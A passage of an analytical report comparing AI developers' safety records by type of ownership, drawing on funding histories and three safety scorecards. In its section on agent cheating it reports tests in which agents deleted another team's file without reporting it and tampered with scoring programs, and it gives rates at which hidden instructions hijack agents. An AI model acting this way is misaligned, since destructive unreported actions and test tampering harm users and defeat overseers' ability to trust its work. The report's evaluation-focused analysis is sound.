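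Self-funding plausibly explains how Surge avoided the risk of its customers' research plans leaking to a competitor that owned part of the company. Developers that competed with Meta worried about such a leak at Scale AI after Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it in June 2025, and Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to take its work elsewhere. No competitor of Surge's customers owned part of Surge. Chen gave up money by turning down investors, and this reduced the chance of a leak, although he may have been thinking only of keeping control.

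In May 2025, a worker sued Surge, alleging that it classified people as contractors when they should have had the rights of employees. Workers had brought similar claims against Scale AI, so the business both companies are in is a more likely cause than Surge's self-funding. Cheap, flexible labour raises profits in that business whoever owns the company.

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge was seeking up to $1 billion in its first outside funding, partly so that employees could sell shares. Employees at a company with no outside investors can still own shares and want cash. Surge's conduct before it sought funding is therefore better evidence about self-funding than its conduct since.

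### Safe Superintelligence, with investors and no product

Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders thought customers would distract them. They announced that their only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and that this plan would shield their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. Supporters of product-first firms think instead that customers keep a developer honest.

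Investors gave SSI $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. The backers included venture funds, Alphabet and the chip maker Nvidia. Their money plausibly explains SSI's main safety choice, which was to sell nothing while it did its research. A self-funded firm couldn't do that without a very rich founder.

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that $3 billion went further in research than it seemed to. He argued that larger developers spend much of their computing on serving customers and much of their staff's time on product features, so their lead in research funding is smaller than their lead in total funding. The same reasoning applies to safety tests, which compete with paying customers for chips at a product-first firm.

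SSI's investors still want a return. A fund that bought shares at a $32 billion valuation needs SSI to be worth $320 billion to make ten times its money, and more if the company issues new shares. With no sales, SSI can reach that value only by persuading later investors that it is close to building something extremely valuable. It has postponed commercial pressure, but that pressure could return suddenly when the $3 billion runs low.

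Competition also affected SSI. Meta tried to buy the company in 2025, according to CNBC. Sutskever was able to refuse because he didn't need the money, but he couldn't stop Meta from hiring his co-founder, Gross, that summer.

Sutskever began to doubt his original plan for reasons other than SSI's funding. He told Patel that SSI might release AI gradually after all, partly because it could take longer to build than he had expected. He also thought people, governments and other companies would prepare better once they had seen powerful AI at work. If he's right, selling a product can sometimes make AI safer, and a developer that hides its work until it's finished may be taking a greater risk than one that releases it gradually.

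Outsiders have little evidence of whether SSI's researchers are doing excellent safety work or building a more capable AI as fast as they can. By the end of 2025, the company had released no model, so it had no release to write a safety report about. It had also published no detailed safety policy and almost nothing about its research.

### Founders who say no

Founders who refuse investors may differ from other founders in ways that also affect safety. Before Midjourney, Holz co-founded Leap Motion, a venture-backed company that made hand-tracking devices. It was once valued at about $300 million and sold for about a tenth of that in 2019. His experience with venture funding may influence how he runs Midjourney as much as his current lack of investors does.

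Liang is an even clearer case. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of his 2026 meeting with investors, describes him as convinced that advanced machine intelligence is the only problem worth solving. He had a similar ambition in 2023, when his hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for everything. If DeepSeek neglected its safeguards, his priorities explain that at least as well as his funding does, since a more cautious founder with the same hedge fund might have built a very different company.

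Sutskever was on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He probably cared about commercial pressure long before anyone invested in SSI, and he chose investors who would accept a company with nothing to sell. SSI's restraint may therefore be better evidence of his views than of how investors generally behave.

Another selection effect is that a company can survive on early sales only if its product is cheap enough to make. Midjourney, for example, had about ten employees when it became profitable. Founders who tried to pay for a large language model out of subscriptions would have left the self-funded group, either by running out of money or by raising venture capital.

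These firms' mistakes also do different kinds of damage. Midjourney's mistakes can deceive voters or deprive artists of income, while a language model with weak safeguards can help someone break into a company's computers. Surge supplies data to developers that do their own testing. Differences in the three firms' incident counts would therefore mostly reflect differences in what they sell.

### Close to the frontier, with a hedge fund

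As of December 2026, no self-funded firm trains general-purpose models at the frontier. DeepSeek came closest. While High-Flyer was its only backer, DeepSeek's R1 model beat OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, as ChinaTalk noted.

By April 2026, the last spring before it took outside money, DeepSeek was further behind. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones. The tests DeepSeek chose to publish suggested a gap of about two months. The eight-month figure is more believable, because CAISI settled on its tests before seeing the results and included some that weren't public. However, V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests.

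A model that trails the best ones can do less harm. Concordia AI found that the August version could help people find and exploit weaknesses in software but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested.

A self-funded firm that can't afford to build a frontier model isn't necessarily safe, because weak safeguards can outweigh the advantage of having a less capable model. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a leading model could help with 100 dangerous tasks and a weaker one with only 60. If jailbreaks worked on each as often as they did on its counterpart in CAISI's 2025 tests, the leading model would help with 8 tasks and the weaker one with about 56. However, some of the 40 tasks that only the leading model could help with might be the most dangerous.

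If DeepSeek catches up with the leading developers now, it will have had $22 billion from its founder and outside investors, and perhaps a listing on the Shanghai exchange.

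## Safety scores compared by type of owner

Outsiders can also compare developers on three public scorecards, which cover how often AI agents cheat, how good companies' safety practices are and how much companies disclose. Several developers changed owners or went public in 2026, so each score has to be matched to the type of owner the company had when it was scored.

### How often AI agents cheat

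Gray Swan, a security start-up, gives AI agents ordinary tasks that they could appear to finish by cheating. In one, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. Agents can also cheat by tampering with the program that scores their work.

The cheating rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched on 1 December 2026, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported that Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario five times. Some of the results were:

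| Model | Developer | Type of owner in December 2026 | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Private with investors | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Private with investors | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Newly listed | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | Long listed | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Newly listed | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | Long listed | 18.6% |
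| Grok 4.7 | xAI | Newly listed, through SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Long listed | 62.8% |

The two best models in the table come from the only private company in it, but scores also vary widely under the same ownership. Google's models are 54.8 percentage points apart, more than the 50.1 points between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Ownership can't explain Google's gap, because the company has the same shareholders whichever model it is building. Flash is Google's cheaper line, and version 3.8 belongs to an older generation than Gemini 4, which may explain some of the gap.

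Comparing companies on this test therefore requires choosing a model to represent each one. Google looks far safer than xAI if Neon represents it, but less safe if Flash does.

Small gaps in the table may also be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same 4.1% rate as Fable 5.2, and Faisal gave its margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%. Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% is barely outside that range and has its own margin of error. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Neon and Flash.

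The order changes on another Gray Swan test, which measures how often hidden instructions hijack an agent. Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Argon first, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%. Both companies have been listed for more than twenty years, so the best and worst results came from the same type of owner.

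Whether a developer releases its model's weights may matter more here. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, another open-weight model, also did badly on hijacking, at 64.7%. On the cheating test, the four open-weight models had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) named Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot among their makers. Nvidia has long been listed, Z.ai is newly listed and Moonshot is private.

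One of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, also chairs the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI did best in the tests. Gray Swan told reporters that it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it sells private tests to developers. It keeps the test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of this suggests that Gray Swan favoured OpenAI, but a second tester without such ties would make the ranking more convincing.

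The cheating test supports no firm conclusion about self-funded firms, because Midjourney makes pictures and videos rather than agents, and DeepSeek has had outside shareholders since June.

### Grades for practices and disclosure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers much more than how models behave. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on nine developers under 37 headings, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas. These included testing for dangerous abilities, harm already caused by products, and plans for controlling far more capable AI. The experts chose how to weigh the evidence within each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

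The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a developer explains where its training data came from. The 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, covered 13 companies, including Midjourney. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

| Type of owner when assessed | Developer | Safety index, 2026 (0–4.3) | Transparency index, 2025 (0–100) |
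|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Google | 2.01 | 41 |
| Listed | Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Listed | Z.ai | 0.88 | Not covered |
| Listed | Alibaba | 0.87 | 26 |
| Private with investors | Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 |
| Private with investors | OpenAI | 2.28 | 35 |
| Private with investors | xAI | 0.65 | 14 |
| Private with investors | Mistral | 0.33 | 18 |
| Self-funded | DeepSeek | 0.47 | 32 |
| Self-funded | Midjourney | Not covered | 14 |

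On the safety index, the four private companies with investors average 1.48 and the four listed companies average 1.27. Without Anthropic, the private average falls to 1.09, below the listed average. Anthropic, which has the highest score on the index, and xAI, one of the three companies that failed, have since gone public.

The lead also disappears on harm that products have already done, the area closest to actual results. Based on the letter grades, the listed companies average about 1.5 and the private ones about 1.2. Mistral and xAI both got an F. The reviewers criticised xAI because Grok had produced sexual images of real people, including children. But Meta, a listed company, got only a D−, partly because of its record on children's safety.

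Transparency scores don't divide clearly by type of owner either. The table leaves out four companies: IBM and Amazon, which have long been listed and scored 95 and 39, and Writer and AI21 Labs, which are private and scored 72 and 66. With these four included, listed companies average 46 and private companies with investors average 42. Without IBM, the listed average is 34.

The two self-funded firms, Midjourney and DeepSeek, average only 23, but two companies are too few to show that self-funded firms disclose less. Midjourney's score of 14 fits the idea that a company without investors has less reason to explain itself. However, xAI had plenty of investors and also scored 14, while DeepSeek scored one point more than Meta.

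### When publishing raises the score

Disclosure is also a large part of the safety index. Suppose Larch tests a model for six weeks and publishes nothing, while a competitor tests for two weeks and publishes a 100-page report. Larch may well have the safer model, but reviewers can only credit tests they know about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little safety work or just not disclosing it.

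The institute also sent every company a survey about its safety practices. The five that returned it have the five highest overall scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more evidence to reward. Returning the survey is one of the 37 headings. Another is endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. That endorsement has more to do with a company's politics than with how it tests its models.

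Another heading covers whether a company's legal structure commits it to putting safety before profit, so using the index to compare types of owner is partly circular. The effect is small. If we average the published letter grades and leave out governance altogether, Anthropic drops from about 2.55 to 2.46 and still comes first, ahead of OpenAI at 2.12 and Google at 2.00.

### The same retreat under different owners

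Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. This finding is more informative about ownership than the grades are, because two of these companies were private when the institute gathered its evidence and the other two had been listed for more than a decade.

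In the first version of its safety rules, Google promised that it "would put on hold" a model that became too dangerous for its safeguards. In the second, it said only that its response "may involve" a pause, and the third had no such commitment. Meta's old rules required it to stop work on a model at the highest level of danger, but the new ones require it to "Develop with Mitigations" instead. OpenAI's rules allow it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

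One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety rules "across the board". The four companies watch one another closely, so their decisions aren't four independent pieces of evidence. Still, if being listed on a stock market were the main reason for dropping such promises, we would expect the two private companies to have kept theirs longer.

This doesn't rule out pressure from investors in general, because all four companies had outside shareholders. The comparison lacks a self-funded developer that promised to pause and then faced the same competition. DeepSeek might have been one, but it had published no safety rules to weaken.

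### Country, product and other differences

The scores differ much more by country than by type of owner. The five American developers on the safety index, counting Google's London-based DeepMind as American, average 1.78, and the three Chinese developers average 0.74. That difference is about five times the gap between investor-funded private companies and listed companies.

Some of the difference in scores may arise because American developers publish voluntary policies, while Chinese developers often follow government rules and draft standards instead. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers notes on Chinese regulation to make the comparison fairer. But DeepSeek, the only self-funded company on the index, is Chinese, so nobody can separate the effect of its funding from the effect of its country.

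Products differ too. Grok can produce sexual images because xAI offers an image generator, a problem Anthropic avoids by not selling one. Size may also matter, because a company with thousands of employees can spare people to write safety policies and answer surveys. Nine or thirteen companies are too few to adjust statistically for all of these differences at once.

Four developers have scores on all three scorecards. If the newest models in the cheating table represent them, their order is:

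| Scorecard | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, 2025 | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
| Safety practices, July 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| Cheating, December 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |

The three scores show no consistent pattern by type of owner. Google, which has long been listed, scored higher than private OpenAI on transparency but lower on the other two. xAI came last every time, both as a private company and later as part of a listed one. Differences between particular companies, such as Anthropic's lead over Google, do persist, but they could come from the companies' leaders, staff or history as easily as from their shareholders.

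### Scores before and after a change of owner

Comparing one company's scores before and after a change of owner avoids many of these problems, because its country, its product and most of its staff stay the same. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the institute's previous index, which came out on 2 December 2025 and covered eight companies. Two of them changed owners or went public before the next edition.

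Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its safety grade slipped from D to D−. It can be compared with two other Chinese developers, neither of which changed its type of ownership. Alibaba, which was already listed, stayed at D−, while DeepSeek, which was still self-funded, fell from D to F. Z.ai's decline was between the two, so its listing had no visible effect, but a few months and a one-step change in grade are too little evidence to rule out a modest one.

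xAI joined SpaceX in February 2026 and fell from D to F, or from fourth place to seventh. This looks like evidence against the new owner, but DeepSeek's grade fell just as far without any change of owner. The institute had also added headings on serious incidents and military use, and xAI failed to return the survey for the first time. Meta, meanwhile, rose from sixth place to fourth under the same controlling shareholder. Reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed after a reshuffle of its leaders.

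No such comparison exists for Anthropic yet. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, more than five months before the company listed. Before its shares began trading, Anthropic must also have done most of the work on the Claude models that Gray Swan tested.

A useful comparison would test future models from Anthropic and from a developer that stayed private on the same scenarios. Suppose that a year after Anthropic's listing, the cheating rate of its best model has risen from 4% to 7%, while the rate for OpenAI's has risen from 1% to 3%. OpenAI's rate rose by two points without a listing, perhaps because newer models are better at finding loopholes. The listing might then explain the remaining point of Anthropic's three-point rise.

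Gray Swan's current test couldn't detect a difference that small. Its margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 was about 3.3 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of scenarios, so cutting it to half a point would take more than 40 times as many scenarios, or over 1,000.

Larger effects would be easier to find, and more listings would make smaller ones easier to find too. OpenAI expects to list in the first half of 2027, and DeepSeek may list early that year. If each company's models began to cheat more after its own listing, but not after the other companies' listings, the pattern would be much less likely to be a coincidence.

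The earlier scores need to come from well before each listing, since managers may start to care about the share price while preparing to sell shares. Even the July index may be too late for Anthropic, which sent regulators its draft prospectus two days before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Tests of how models behave would also be more reliable than transparency scores, because a listing by itself forces a company to publish more.
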